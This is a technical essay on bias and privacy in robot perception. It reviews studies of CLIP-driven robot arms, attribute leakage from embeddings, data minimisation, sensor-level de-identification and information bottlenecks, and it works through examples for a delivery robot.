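An open-vocabulary model can respond to words that no engineer put on a list. With CLIP, a user can type candidate labels without supplying any training data. The model turns each label into an embedding and picks the one closest to the picture's embedding. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) used celebrities' names as labels. The model picked the right name for 59.2% of pictures when there were 100 names, and 43.3% when there were 1,000. CLIP is poor at matching strangers' faces, but it had presumably seen many of these celebrities' faces next to their names during training.

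The choice of labels also changes the answers. Agarwal and colleagues gave CLIP 14 labels combining race and gender, plus others such as "criminal", "thief" and "animal". CLIP classified 29.5% of pictures of people aged 10 to 19 under the crime-related or animal labels. When they added the label "child" and ran the same model on the same pictures, this fell to 14.7%.

In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) audited CLIPort, a published method for controlling a tabletop robot arm, to test what happens when CLIP helps steer a machine. CLIPort takes an overhead image with depth information and a typed command, and predicts where the arm should grasp and release. Its designers included a frozen copy of CLIP to help match words to objects. The network that predicts the two locations receives CLIP's embedding of the command, so a word can affect which object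 the arm selects.

The audit took place entirely in simulation. Hundt and colleagues covered virtual blocks with passport-style photographs from the Chicago Face Database, whose 597 subjects had stated their own race and sex. In each trial, two blocks showing people from different groups sat near a brown box, and the arm could take up to three actions. The 62 commands had the form "pack the doctor block in the brown box", with "doctor" replaced by words such as "person", "criminal" and "homemaker", by colours, or by slurs. Nothing in the photographs showed whether anyone was a doctor or a criminal.

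Over 1.3 million trials, the arm packed blocks showing Black women least often, in 37.5% of the trials in which they appeared, and blocks showing Asian men most often, in 49.1%. The rate was 11.3 percentage points higher for White men than for Black women, 8.8 points higher for Black men and 7.1 points higher for White women. The average rate across the four racial groups was about 6.7 points higher for men than for women. The paper's text rounds these two averages to 50% and 40%, which makes the gap look larger. All these figures pool the 62 commands, including neutral ones such as "pack the block in the brown box".

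The study's most quoted results, about "criminals" and "janitors", are among its weaker ones. Hundt and colleagues report that the arm chose Black men's blocks about 10% more often when told to pack the "criminal" block than when told to pack the "person" block, and Latino men's blocks about 10% more often for "janitor" than for "person". Each figure compares two commands for the same group, after adjusting for how often the arm chose White men. Georgia Tech's 2022 press release, *Flawed AI Makes Robots Racist, Sexist*, presented them as comparisons with White men. In the paper's detailed results, neither increase is marked as statistically significant, though the increase for Black and Latina women under the "homemaker" command is.

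The "homemaker" result is also better evidence that CLIP was responsible. Hundt and colleagues didn't run the arm without CLIP, so part of the overall gap could have had another source, such as CLIPort's other vision layers being worse at picking out some faces. Such a difference would not easily explain why the gap changed with the wording, since the photographs were the same.

The arm packed nothing in 33% of trials, which Hundt and colleagues counted as successful refusals. They compared this rate with that of an immobilised arm, which refuses 100% of the time. CLIPort has no step for judging whether a command makes sense, so it looks for the best match to "criminal" just as it would for "yellow".

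Robots increasingly use language models to plan, and these models can respond to a person's trait when their input names it. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B short robot tasks that included a description of a person, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the available options. In a security patrol task, Mistral gave "high risk" a probability of at least 0.7 for people described as Palestinian, Muslim or Middle Eastern. In an office-cleaning task, GPT-3.5 gave a probability of at least 0.8 that a child's or teenager's room was dirty. It did the same for an occupant described as "gypsy" but not for one described as "Romani", although the words refer to the same people.

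Azeem and colleagues wrote the traits into the prompts instead of using a camera, so their results show that these models will use a trait once they have it, but don't show how often perception would supply one. Both models are now old, and the exact probabilities may not carry over to current ones. Still, the same risk could arise on the street robot. If its perception module passed the planner captions such as "an elderly woman with a stick", it would expose age and sex as text, the form a language model handles best.

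Vision-language-action policies map camera images and a typed command directly to movements. Research on shortcuts in these policies has mostly covered objects and surroundings. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traced their reliance on irrelevant features to the way developers pool recordings from many sources. Each source has little variety and differs sharply from the others, so a detail such as the camera angle can reveal which task the robot is supposed to do. Researchers seem to have done little testing of whether the policies also treat people differently by race, sex or age.

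The closest recent evidence comes from vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures and often provide the starting weights for such policies. In *Ask Me Again Differently*, Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) showed five of these models 5,010 pictures of people and asked whether each person had traits such as loyalty or snobbishness, which nobody can see in a photograph, phrasing each question in five ways. To calculate a bias score, they counted the traits, out of 100, for which the probability of "yes" differed significantly between groups, then averaged the counts for gender, race, age and skin tone. The models scored between 98 and 100.

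The score counts significant differences without measuring their size, and with thousands of pictures even a tiny difference can be significant, so the result may be less severe than it sounds. A trait also counts if any one of the five phrasings reaches the 5% threshold. If the five tests were independent, a model with no bias would still score about 23. The results are far above that, so the models respond to something about the people in the pictures, but we can't tell from the score whether the response is large enough to change what a robot does.

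### New heads on old features

An engineer can also deliberately give a controller a new attribute with fairly little work. Suppose the delivery company decides that its robot should greet adults but not children. An engineer labels some pictures of pedestrians, runs them through the frozen backbone and trains a small head to predict "child" from the embeddings. For an embedding of 768 numbers, a linear head needs 769 weights, including one constant. A software update can then send the head's output to the controller as a new field. The backbone and the existing heads still produce the same outputs as before, so a test of how well the robot finds pedestrians or kerbs would not detect the new head.

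If the company has stored old embeddings, the new head works on those too, so it can classify people who walked past the robot before anyone thought to classify them this way. With CLIP, the engineer may not need labelled pictures, because the embedding of a phrase such as "a photo of a child" can serve as the head's weights.

Askari and Golnari show that a simple head can recover patient attributes from features built for something else. They trained linear probes on X-ray embeddings from three backbones, including an ordinary DINOv2 trained on everyday photographs. From DINOv2's embeddings of chest X-rays, the probes predicted sex with an AUC of 0.98, age group with 0.85 and self-reported race with 0.76. Doctors cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray, so an engineer who asked a radiologist which attributes such an embedding could reveal would get an incomplete list.

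A successful probe is stronger evidence that a system could be repurposed than that its existing controller uses an attribute. If a probe can predict age, today's controller could use age, but it may not. The probe is itself an age classifier, however, so training it shows that somebody could add one later. A failed probe is less conclusive, because an engineer might succeed by using a larger head or retraining the backbone.

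A new head can also leak information about the people whose pictures trained it. In Askari and Golnari's tests with RAD-DINO on CheXpert, an attacker trying to tell training patients from others achieved an AUC of 0.69 against a linear head and 0.91 against a small neural network trained for 30 passes through the data. The two heads were about equally good at diagnosis. Stopping the network after five passes lowered the attacker's AUC to 0.69 with almost no loss of accuracy. This gives an engineer adding a "child" head a reason to keep it simple and train it briefly.

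## Sending fewer fields to the controller

The most direct way to stop a controller from using an attribute it doesn't need is to leave that attribute out of the perception module's output. Passing on only the features the task needs is called feature minimisation. Engineers can also train a network to compress its own output, but a list of named fields has the advantage that anyone can read it and question what it includes.

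An engineer who wanted to minimise the street robot's interface would work through five steps:

1. State the task precisely enough to test, for example "reach the customer without touching anyone or forcing them off the pavement".
2. List every field that perception could send about a pedestrian, from position and velocity to the full embedding.
3. Remove fields or coarsen them, for instance by rounding heights to the nearest half metre.
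4. Run the robot again and measure how much worse it does the task.
5. Train probes on everything that still crosses the interface, and measure how well they infer age, sex and other withheld attributes.

The fifth step is the easiest to skip. Once the field called "age" has gone and the robot still works, the job looks finished.

### Minimisation as an optimisation problem

Data protection laws in many countries tell organisations to limit personal data to what a stated purpose requires. Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, turned this duty into an optimisation problem. Their data is a table with a row for each of n people and a column for each of p features. A second table of the same size, B, marks every entry as kept or withheld, and ‖B‖₁ is the number of entries kept. The problem is then:

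minimise ‖B‖₁ subject to J(θ̂) − J(θ*) ≤ α, where θ̂ minimises (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ ⊙ Bᵢ), yᵢ)

The second half describes ordinary training on the reduced table. The model f_θ receives only the kept entries of each person's row, xᵢ ⊙ Bᵢ, and training picks the parameters θ̂ that minimize its average error ℓ against the correct answers yᵢ. The first half is a search for the smallest table that is still good enough. J is the model's average error on the complete data, θ* is a model trained on all the data, and α is the loss of quality the designer will accept.

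Nobody can solve this exactly for a table of realistic size. With 1,000 people and seven features, there are 2⁷⁰⁰⁰ ways to fill in B, and testing each one requires training a model. Ganesh and colleagues therefore used approximate methods. On records from a bank's telemarketing campaign, an evolutionary algorithm kept only 18.75% of the entries, and accuracy dropped by 2%.

There was also no single necessary set of data. Five runs of the same algorithm, with different random choices, each kept a quarter of the entries, and no two of the resulting datasets overlapped by more than 25.51%. A designer may therefore be able to choose, from many equally useful sets of fields, one that leaks less.

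A smaller dataset did not reliably leak less. On images of handwritten digits, an attacker who held the original images could match them to their reduced versions almost perfectly, even after most of the algorithms had discarded about 80% of the data. Removing whole columns, as a fixed interface does, did not effectively reduce this risk on either dataset, because the remaining columns could still single people out. Ganesh and colleagues reduced it more by penalising features that take many distinct values, which on the digits cut the risk of re-identification by more than half for the same loss of accuracy. An engineer should therefore run the fifth step during the search for fields, while there are still alternatives.

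That work concerns the data used to train a model. Tran and Fioretto (2023), in *Data Minimization at Inference Time*, studied a question closer to the controller's situation, which is how much a person has to disclose when a trained model makes a decision about them. Their example is a loan model that computes job − 0.5 × location + 0.5 × income, with every feature scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and approves the loan if the result is at least 0. An applicant whose job scores 1.0 gets the loan whatever the other two values are, since the lowest possible total is 0. For an applicant whose job scores −0.9, the total could be anything from −1.9 to 0.1, so the model needs more information. If that applicant's location is 1.0, the highest possible total is −0.9, and the model can refuse the loan without the applicant disclosing their income.

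Tran and Fioretto call the disclosed features a core feature set if they determine the decision with probability at least 1 − δ, given the uncertainty about the undisclosed features. Their algorithm requests one feature at a time, choosing the one expected to settle the decision fastest, and stops when it has a core set. They found that some people need to disclose only about 10% of their features to get the same accuracy as with full disclosure.

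The 10% figure is the best case across several datasets. It counts only the features that the experimenters had labelled sensitive, and the model already had the others. For neural networks, accuracy was very close to that of full disclosure but not guaranteed to equal it. The 10% also doesn't measure how much stays secret, because a curious lender could estimate a person's undisclosed features from their correlations with the disclosed ones, as the algorithm does to decide what to request next.

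The street robot could use a similar rule. If a pedestrian is 30 metres away and walking in the opposite direction, position and velocity are enough to show that the robot need not brake, so perception could send body dimensions only for people nearby. The controller would have to handle missing fields, and an auditor would have to check the rule as well as the list of fields.

### Height as a proxy for age

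A proxy is a permitted feature from which someone can infer a withheld attribute. One example is height, which is one of the seven numbers in the street robot's description of a pedestrian.

Suppose that 10% of pedestrians are children, and that 80% of children but only 2% of adults fall below some height threshold. Among 1,000 pedestrians, 80 of the 100 children and 18 of the 900 adults are below the threshold. A controller that receives box heights but no age field can therefore infer that a pedestrian below the threshold is a child with probability 80/98, or about 0.82, compared with 0.10 without the height.

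Coarsening the height, for example to "short" or "tall", may not help. The calculation uses only whether the box is above or below the threshold, so the coarser value could leak just as much. A controller trained on operators who slowed down near children could learn to slow down for short boxes, and it would then also slow down for wheelchair users and short adults.

The inference also depends on where the robot is. Outside a school where half the pedestrians are children, the same short box marks a child with probability 0.98. In an office district where 1% are children, the probability is 0.29. The fields are identical in both places, so an engineer who measured leakage in the office district would badly underestimate it for the school.

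Removing height altogether is worth trying, because a low robot that stays on the pavement may need only a person's footprint to steer around them. The fourth step would test this. But width and walking speed also vary with age, so the engineer would still have to probe the remaining fields together.

### Cutting at the sensor

An engineer can remove information at the sensor, inside the perception module, or at the point of export to the controller. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) surveys 112 methods for hiding faces and concludes that where to intervene is "primarily a choice of trust model rather than a choice of algorithm". People don't have to trust the software behind a camera that never records faces, but if software removes the faces later, they have to trust everything that handles the picture first.

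Lowering the resolution is the simplest way to restrict what the sensor captures. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB Inputs*, had an indoor robot find a sofa, chair, table or painting using colour images of 16 by 16 pixels. A network trained for such images turned each one into a map labelling every region by object type. The robot reached its target in 34 of 40 trials (85%), compared with 37 of 40 (92.5%) for a system using images of 384 by 384 pixels.

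They also showed 130 pictures of faces, bank cards, passports and private chats to a vision-language model. When they asked whether a picture contained readable private information, its answer was yes for 73% of the full-size pictures, 34% at 32 by 32 pixels and none at 16 by 16. When they asked only whether private information was present, the answer was still yes for 52% of the 16-by-16 pictures, partly because the outline of a bank card is recognisable even when its number is not. A pedestrian's outline could similarly reveal height and build. The robot's camera took full-size pictures, which software then shrank, so the experiment measured how well a robot can navigate with a low-resolution sensor but did not provide the privacy protection of one.

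*Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found a preference, in a survey of 62 people, for capturing low-resolution images over processing sharp ones afterwards. A second survey, of 149 people, asked at what resolution a picture no longer contained private information. The most common answer was 32 by 32 pixels when the robot was more than 3 metres away, but 16 by 16 at about 1 metre, since a nearby face or document fills more of the picture. The paper suggests lowering the resolution as the robot approaches people. For the street robot, this would remove detail about the people it is most likely to hit, so its designer would need to test collisions as well as navigation.

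Participants in the first survey also regarded depth images, which record distance instead of colour, as more private than ordinary ones, but depth images are not anonymous. In *Face in the Beam*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) scanned people's faces with a car's lidar and tried to match the scans to ordinary photographs. They tested ten people who were not in the system's training data, using a gallery that also included photographs of many others. For two of the ten, the system always ranked the right person among its top ten candidates after combining evidence from several scans. For five, it never did. The faces were 0.6 to 1.0 metres from the sensor under controlled conditions, and a lidar gets far fewer points from a face across the street. But a pavement robot passes people at close range, so its designer can't assume that depth data hides identity.

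Thermal cameras hide some things better than others. *Thermal-Only Crowd Counting with Deployment-Time Privacy Protection* (2026) presents a system that, once deployed, counts people using only thermal cameras, with accuracy competitive with systems that also use ordinary ones. But *The Use of AI for Thermal Emotion Recognition* (2020) cites a 2016 experiment in which software judged people's sex from full-body images. Its equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where it misclassifies men and women equally often, was 19.6% with thermal images and 16.5% with visible ones. Guessing would give 50%, so switching to thermal hid very little about sex.

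Lenses can also blur a face before the sensor records it. Defocus alone may be reversible, according to *Privacy-preserving Optics for Enhancing Protection in Face De-identification* (2024). Newer designs instead use a phase mask, an optical element that alters the incoming light. Designers use a training procedure to choose the mask's shape so that the picture can still be used for a task such as estimating people's poses.

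Lian, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Imaging for Privacy-Preserving Visual Sensing*, explain the limitation of any fixed optical design by describing the camera as a set of independent channels, each of which transmits one pattern in the scene. A channel carries at most ½ log₂(1 + s²P/σ²) bits, where s is its strength, P the power of the signal and σ² the power of the noise. This maximum is half a bit if the transmitted signal, s²P, is as strong as the noise, and about 0.007 bits if it is a hundredth as strong. Weakening a channel therefore hides its pattern from everyone, while keeping it strong leaves the pattern available to anyone who knows the optics.

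Their own camera avoids this choice by changing its optics at random for every frame and keeping the settings secret. With the settings, software could reconstruct faces well enough to tell whether two pictures showed the same person with an AUC of 0.91. Without them, the AUC was 0.67, even counting only attacks that recovered something a face detector recognised as a face. This protects stored recordings but would do little to restrict a controller, because a controller that needed the reconstructed pictures would also need the settings and would then receive the faces. The permanent loss that Lian and colleagues wanted to avoid is therefore an advantage when the aim is to restrict a controller's input.

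### Cutting inside perception or at export

A restriction at the sensor affects every task. The street robot's kerb finder would have to work with the same blurred picture as its pedestrian detector, even if only the detector's output raised a privacy concern. Engineers can avoid this by leaving the camera unchanged and discarding information inside the perception module. The module could, for example, turn each picture into a map of pavement, people and walls, then delete the picture and its embedding. The full picture still exists for a moment, and Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that an attacker who has broken into the robot could copy it then.

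Designers can remove fields from the perception module's output while letting the module keep them internally. This is the easiest restriction to make, but a software update can undo it, which is not true of a blurred lens. It makes no difference to the controller where the information is removed.

Gong and colleagues note in their survey that research on robot privacy has lagged behind research on robot security. One recent study, Xu and Ayday's *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely* (2026), examines in detail the effect of limiting what robots export. They simulated household robots whose perception could use everything it sensed, but which exported only what a particular task required. They assumed that the attacker received the complete export, as a cloud service that plans routes would, and knew how the robot had produced it. They trained the attacks on 80 scenes from AI2-THOR, a simulator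 of household interiors, used another 20 to choose the best version of each attack, and tested that version on 20 more.

The navigation test compared three maps of the floor the robot could reach. The metric map gives positions in real coordinates. The normalised map keeps the shape of the floor but removes its absolute scale and origin. The topological map records only which places connect to each other, without coordinates or distances. None of the maps includes object names. A planner completed all 1,000 test journeys with each map, and the average path ratio, a measure of route quality, was the same for all three.

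Xu and Ayday then measured how easily an attacker could link two versions of a map to the same scene. They dropped some features from a copy of each test map, added noise, and had software pick the most similar of the 20 originals. They also trained classifiers to infer the type of room and whether it contained privacy-sensitive objects. The classifiers' scores are macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and averages over categories, with 1 being perfect. The last column gives the score for guessing at random or always giving the most common answer. They repeated only the navigation and linking tests on ProcTHOR, a second collection of simulated homes.

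| Test | Metric | Normalised | Topological | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene re-linked, AI2-THOR | 0.970 | 0.532 | 0.782 | 0.050 |
| Scene re-linked, ProcTHOR | 1.000 | 0.573 | 0.497 | 0.050 |
| Room type inferred, AI2-THOR | 0.736 | 0.479 | 0.558 | 0.100 |
| Sensitive objects inferred, AI2-THOR | 0.928 | 0.412 | 0.567 | 0.444 |

Replacing the metric map with the normalised one cut the re-linking rate by more than 40 percentage points in both collections, with no measured loss in navigation performance. A designer who measured only navigation would have no reason to prefer any of these maps.

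The choice between the other two maps is harder because a designer can't tell how easily a map can be re-linked from how much detail it appears to omit. The topological map contains less explicit information than the normalised one, but it was easier to re-link in AI2-THOR. In ProcTHOR the normalised map was easier to re-link, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the two may be about equally linkable in those homes.

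In a second task, the robot had to go to a particular object. Perception located the object and sent the planner its category, its coordinates, a region containing it, an anonymous number, or a point on the planner's map. The robot succeeded 99.5% of the time with every option. The attacker's score for inferring the category was 1.000 when perception sent the category itself, 0.077 when it sent a region, and 0.053 when it sent a point on the map. Always guessing the most common category would score 0.005, so the region and the point still revealed a little about the category.

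However, the planner still needed the layout of the home, which revealed as much as before. The attacker's score was 0.644 for room type and 0.913 for sensitive objects regardless of how the export described the target, so hiding the word "sofa" protected only that one fact.

In the third task, checking for collisions, limiting what the attacker could infer also made detection less accurate. The export described each obstacle as an unlabelled box, but the attacker could often infer what an object was from the box's position and size, with a score of 0.704 across 92 categories. Rounding every position and dimension to one decimal place lowered this score to 0.556, but it also lowered the F1 score for detecting collisions from 1.000 to 0.950. The attacker could still identify the type of room perfectly. A designer might reasonably decide against this rounding for a robot that moves among pedestrians.

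The results also depended on how much of the exported information the attack used. Xu and Ayday reviewed 33 combinations of export and attack and found that 26 of the attacks had used only part of the available information, such as summary statistics. They then gave these attacks richer features from the same exports. On the metric map, the weaker attack had scored 0.405 at inferring sensitive objects, which is below the baseline and would have made the map look safe. With the richer features, the score rose to 0.928.

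All of this took place in simulation, and ProcTHOR is not a fully independent check because it runs on the same engine as AI2-THOR. The re-linking test used damaged copies of a single map, whereas a real attacker would have maps from separate visits, with furniture moved and different sensor errors. Xu and Ayday also did not test what an attacker could learn by combining many exports over time. Their method gives no formal guarantee, because the scores measure only the attacks they tried and a better attack could recover more.

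## Information bottlenecks and the limit on what they can hide

A designer can delete named fields from a list, but an embedding has none to delete. Information about age is usually spread over many of its 768 numbers, each of which also helps to describe other things. An information bottleneck trains a network to produce a new message for the controller. The training objective rewards information about the task and penalises all other information about the picture, so nobody has to specify in advance what to remove.

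### Mutual information and the objective

The objective needs a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Mutual information is the number of bits by which learning Z reduces uncertainty about X, on average. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In symbols:

I(X;Z) = Σ p(x,z) log₂ [p(x,z) / (p(x)p(z))]

The sum runs over every pair of values. If X and Z are independent, p(x,z) equals p(x)p(z), so every logarithm is zero and the total is zero. If X is a fair coin flip and Z is a copy of it, each of the two matching pairs has probability ½, while p(x)p(z) is ¼, so the total is log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

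Let X be the picture, Y the answer the task requires, and Z the message that perception sends to the controller. In 1999 Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed choosing Z to

maximise I(Z;Y) − βI(Z;X)

The first term rewards information about the answer, and the second penalizes all information about the picture, including the useful information. β sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the street robot's picture contains just three independent fair bits: whether the nearest pedestrian is in the way, whether that pedestrian is a child, and whether they are wearing a hat. The robot should brake if the pedestrian is in the way, so the first bit is Y. With β = 0.1, the possible messages score as follows.

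| Message | I(Z;Y) | I(Z;X) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three bits | 1 | 3 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 |
| Task bit and child bit | 1 | 2 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Task bit only | 1 | 1 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sending only the task bit scores best, so the objective discards age even though no one specified that it should. If β were above 1, sending nothing would score best.

Real attributes are rarely independent of the task. Near a school, the child bit might agree with the task bit 80% of the time. Sending the task bit alone is still best, but anyone who reads it can guess whether the pedestrian is a child with 80% accuracy instead of 50%. Each of the two matching pairs has probability 0.4 and each of the two mismatched pairs 0.1, so the mutual information is 0.8 × log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.4, or about 0.28 bits. Raising β removes those 0.28 bits only if it is high enough to block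 the task bit as well.

Relevance under this objective also depends entirely on the training data, so a shortcut that predicts the recorded actions counts as information about the task. Suppose perception can detect children but not the broken paving that made the operators slow down outside the school. If slowing agrees with the child bit 80% of the time, sending that bit adds 0.28 to the objective and incurs a penalty of 0.1, so the bottleneck keeps it.

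### How the variational version is trained

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for camera images, because that would require knowing the probability of every possible picture. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced each one with a bound that a neural network can optimise. Training repeats these steps for each picture:

1. An encoder network reads the picture and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the message.
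2. The program draws each number at random from the bell curve with that mean and standard deviation.
3. A decoder network predicts the answer from the message. The less probable it considered the correct answer, the larger the loss.
4. The program adds β times a penalty for how far each bell curve lies from a standard one, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
5. The training procedure adjusts both networks to reduce the total.

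For one number in the message, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), divided by ln 2 to convert it to bits. If μ is 0 and σ is 1 whatever the picture shows, the penalty is zero and the number is pure noise. A number with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a penalty of about 3.3 bits. To send information, the encoder has to shift the mean or reduce the noise, and either change increases the penalty.

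The average penalty is never smaller than I(Z;X), so if it averages 5 bits, no reader of the message, however powerful, can extract more than 5 bits on average about anything in the picture. But this guarantee limits only the total amount of information. A person's recorded sex amounts to at most one bit when there are two categories, so a message within the 5-bit limit can still reveal it.

Bottlenecks tuned for accuracy tend to let through more information than the task needs. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Alemi and colleagues used a bottleneck to reduce the error rate from 1.38% to 1.13%. Their best results came when the bound on I(Z;X), the information the representation keeps about the input, was roughly 10 to 100 bits, although naming one of ten digits takes only 3.3. When they raised β enough to push the information below 3.3 bits, the error rate rose sharply. Picking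 one person out of 500 takes about 9 bits, and picking one out of eight billion takes about 33. The surplus bits in a digit classifier presumably describe handwriting, and the bound may overstate how many there are, but an engineer who sets β by accuracy alone has no reason to remove them.

### Controllers that use less information

People catch a ball without estimating its speed or the wind. Psychologists have found that they run so as to keep the ball at a constant position in their field of view, and this brings them to the landing point. Pacelli and Majumdar (2018), in *Task-Driven Estimation and Control via Information Bottlenecks*, looked for a way to find such frugal strategies automatically. Their controller receives only a set of "task-relevant variables", and they chose both the variables and the controller to minimise

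Σₜ [expected cost at time t + (1/β) I(state; task-relevant variables)]

The state fully describes the robot and whatever it has to deal with, including their positions and velocities. The cost measures how badly the robot does the task and replaces I(Z;Y). Here a larger β means a weaker penalty, the reverse of the convention above.

One test used a corridor of five squares, with a goal in the third and lava in the fifth. The robot's sensor reported the wrong square half the time. A conventional controller estimated the robot's position, acted on the estimate and sometimes sent the robot into the lava. The bottleneck produced a controller that moved the robot left three times, which brought it to the wall wherever it had started, and then right twice to the goal. This controller barely needed the sensor, so the sensor's errors did no harm. In another simulation, a single task-relevant variable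 was enough to control where a hopping robot landed.

They also proved an upper limit on the cost when the robot has to estimate its variables from unreliable sensors. The limit falls as the mutual information falls, but it applies only to estimation errors up to a size proportional to the mutual information. A tighter bottleneck therefore gives a lower limit over a narrower range of errors.

That method needed a mathematical model of the robot and its sensors, which nobody has for a camera. Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks*, replaced the model with trial and error and used a separate neural network to estimate the mutual information. They tried several values of β and, among the controllers whose cost was within a set maximum, kept the one with the lowest mutual information. They compared it with a controller of the same design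 trained only to minimise cost.

In the ball-catching task, a simulated robot used colour images of 64 by 64 pixels and had to move along a line to be under the ball when it landed. Training always took place in front of the same red brick wall. In the grasping task, a simulated arm used a depth image and had to lift a mug, which was never turned more than 45 degrees either way during training. The figures for grasping and for ball-catching under new conditions each come from 1,000 trials.

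| Test | Ordinary controller | Bottleneck controller |
|---|---|---|
| Ball: average miss, training conditions | 0.09 m | 0.18 m |
| Ball: average miss, heavy image noise | 1.87 m | 0.27 m |
| Ball: average miss, third new backdrop | 1.39 m | 0.26 m |
| Ball: average miss, first new backdrop | 1.83 m | 1.23 m |
| Ball: average miss, new backdrop of similar red | 0.09 m | 0.15 m |
| Mug: failed grasps, training conditions | 10.7% | 9.4% |
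| Mug: failed grasps, any angle | 18.2% | 13.2% |
| Mug: failed grasps, wider range of positions | 36.7% | 35.8% |

Under familiar conditions the bottleneck controller missed the ball by twice as much, a loss of accuracy Pacelli and Majumdar had accepted when they set the maximum cost. With heavy noise it did about seven times better. It also did better on six of the seven new backdrops, though on some of them it still missed by a long way.

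The mug results match the theory more closely. The bottleneck helped the controller cope with new angles, which hardly matter for lifting a mug because it looks much the same from most sides. It did not clearly help with new positions, although position matters a great deal for lifting. Both controllers failed over a third of the time when the mug appeared in new positions, and the gap between them was small enough to be chance.

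### Bottlenecks in current robot policies

Robot builders now put bottlenecks between large pretrained models and the networks that choose movements. *IronMan* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) attaches one to a video generator with five billion parameters. The generator's features describe how a scene is likely to change, but they also include much detail needed only for drawing it. The bottleneck condenses these features into 36 short lists of numbers, called tokens, and then applies the variational penalty.

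Zhang and colleagues tested the policy on LIBERO-Plus, which puts familiar simulated tasks into altered scenes. The policy succeeded 73.4% of the time without a bottleneck, 73.2% with only the penalty, 74.3% with only the condensing step, and 79.1% with both. The improvement varied a lot with the kind of alteration. Success rose from 61.3% to 78.3% under sensor noise but only from 63.3% to 64.4% with new backgrounds, which are perhaps the clearest case of irrelevant detail. On real robots arranging flowers, fruit and parcels, the policy's average score dropped from 91 to 57 out of 100 when they changed the tabletop.

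A similar penalty seriously reduced task success in another study. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, built a small policy on DINOv2, which turned each camera image into 256 tokens. Success on the original LIBERO tasks rose from 83.2% to 97.0% when the policy used the typed instruction to select and combine these into 48 tokens. Adding the variational penalty to the 48 tokens lowered success to 75.9%. In the group of tasks where the robot can know what to do only from the instruction, success fell from 95.8% to 33.0%.

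Chen and colleagues attribute this to the penalty pushing every token towards the same bell curve, whatever the instruction. When they swapped the instruction but kept the picture, the tokens changed by 49.7% without the penalty and by 13.6% with it. IronMan scored 97.8% on the same group of tasks with its penalty in place, so the harm isn't inevitable. The two systems differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

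Other results are more favourable. *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports that a bottleneck consistently improved robots trained by imitation on LIBERO and another set of tasks. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Information Filtering via Variational Regularization for Robot Manipulation*, placed a bottleneck inside the network that generates movements. In one version, success rose from 61% to 88% at opening a microwave but fell from 49% to 42% at one placing task. A bottleneck in that position cannot restrict the interface, because the controller has already received everything before the penalty applies. *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (2026) argues instead for dividing the scene into separate objects, so that the structure of the message partly serves the purpose of a penalty.

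### Robustness and privacy

All these experiments measured whether a robot could do its task, often in altered surroundings. None of the measurements reported here shows whether someone could read a personal attribute from the message. The tasks involved balls, mugs and flowers, so no passers-by had their privacy at stake.

A system can have robustness or privacy without the other. Suppose a controller receives two bits, one for whether to brake and one for the pedestrian's sex, and ignores the second. Swapping men for women never changes its driving, yet anyone who reads the interface learns every pedestrian's sex. Now suppose perception sends only the brake bit, but works it out from the colour of people's coats because coat colour predicted braking in the training data. This bit reveals little about anybody, but the robot will start hitting people when coat colours change.

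The robot bottlenecks are weak evidence of privacy, partly because Pacelli and Majumdar's objective penalizes only information about the state. In the ball-catching task, the state consists of positions and velocities and doesn't include the wall. If a street robot's state were defined in the same way, the objective wouldn't penalize information about a pedestrian's clothes unless that information also revealed something about position or velocity.

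IronMan's penalty applies to the whole set of visual features, but its guarantee depends on noise. The policy receives random draws from the bell curves during training, but in use it receives their means, without noise. The bound calculated in training therefore no longer limits what a reader could extract from the 1,152 numbers in the message.

A message with fewer tokens can still be large. Each of Chen and colleagues' 48 tokens contains 768 numbers, as many as the full embedding of a pedestrian on the street robot. *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026), which uses a variational bottleneck to steer real robots, calls the method "more of a regularizer than an invariance guarantee", meaning that it encourages a network to ignore irrelevant variation without ensuring that it does.

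A bottleneck can expose someone even when its measured mutual information is very low, because mutual information is an average. Suppose that one pedestrian in 1,000 is a particular local politician and that the message contains a flag set only for her. The flag carries about 0.011 bits on average, which would look negligible, yet it identifies her every time. A stricter test has to measure what an observer can guess from the message.

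### Least privilege and fundamental leakage

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A program that prints documents, for example, should not be able to read email. Several researchers have since proposed the same rule for embeddings, which would share only the features relevant to the task. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, were the first to define this proposal formally, and proved that it often cannot be met. *No More, No Less* (2026) applies the principle to language models.

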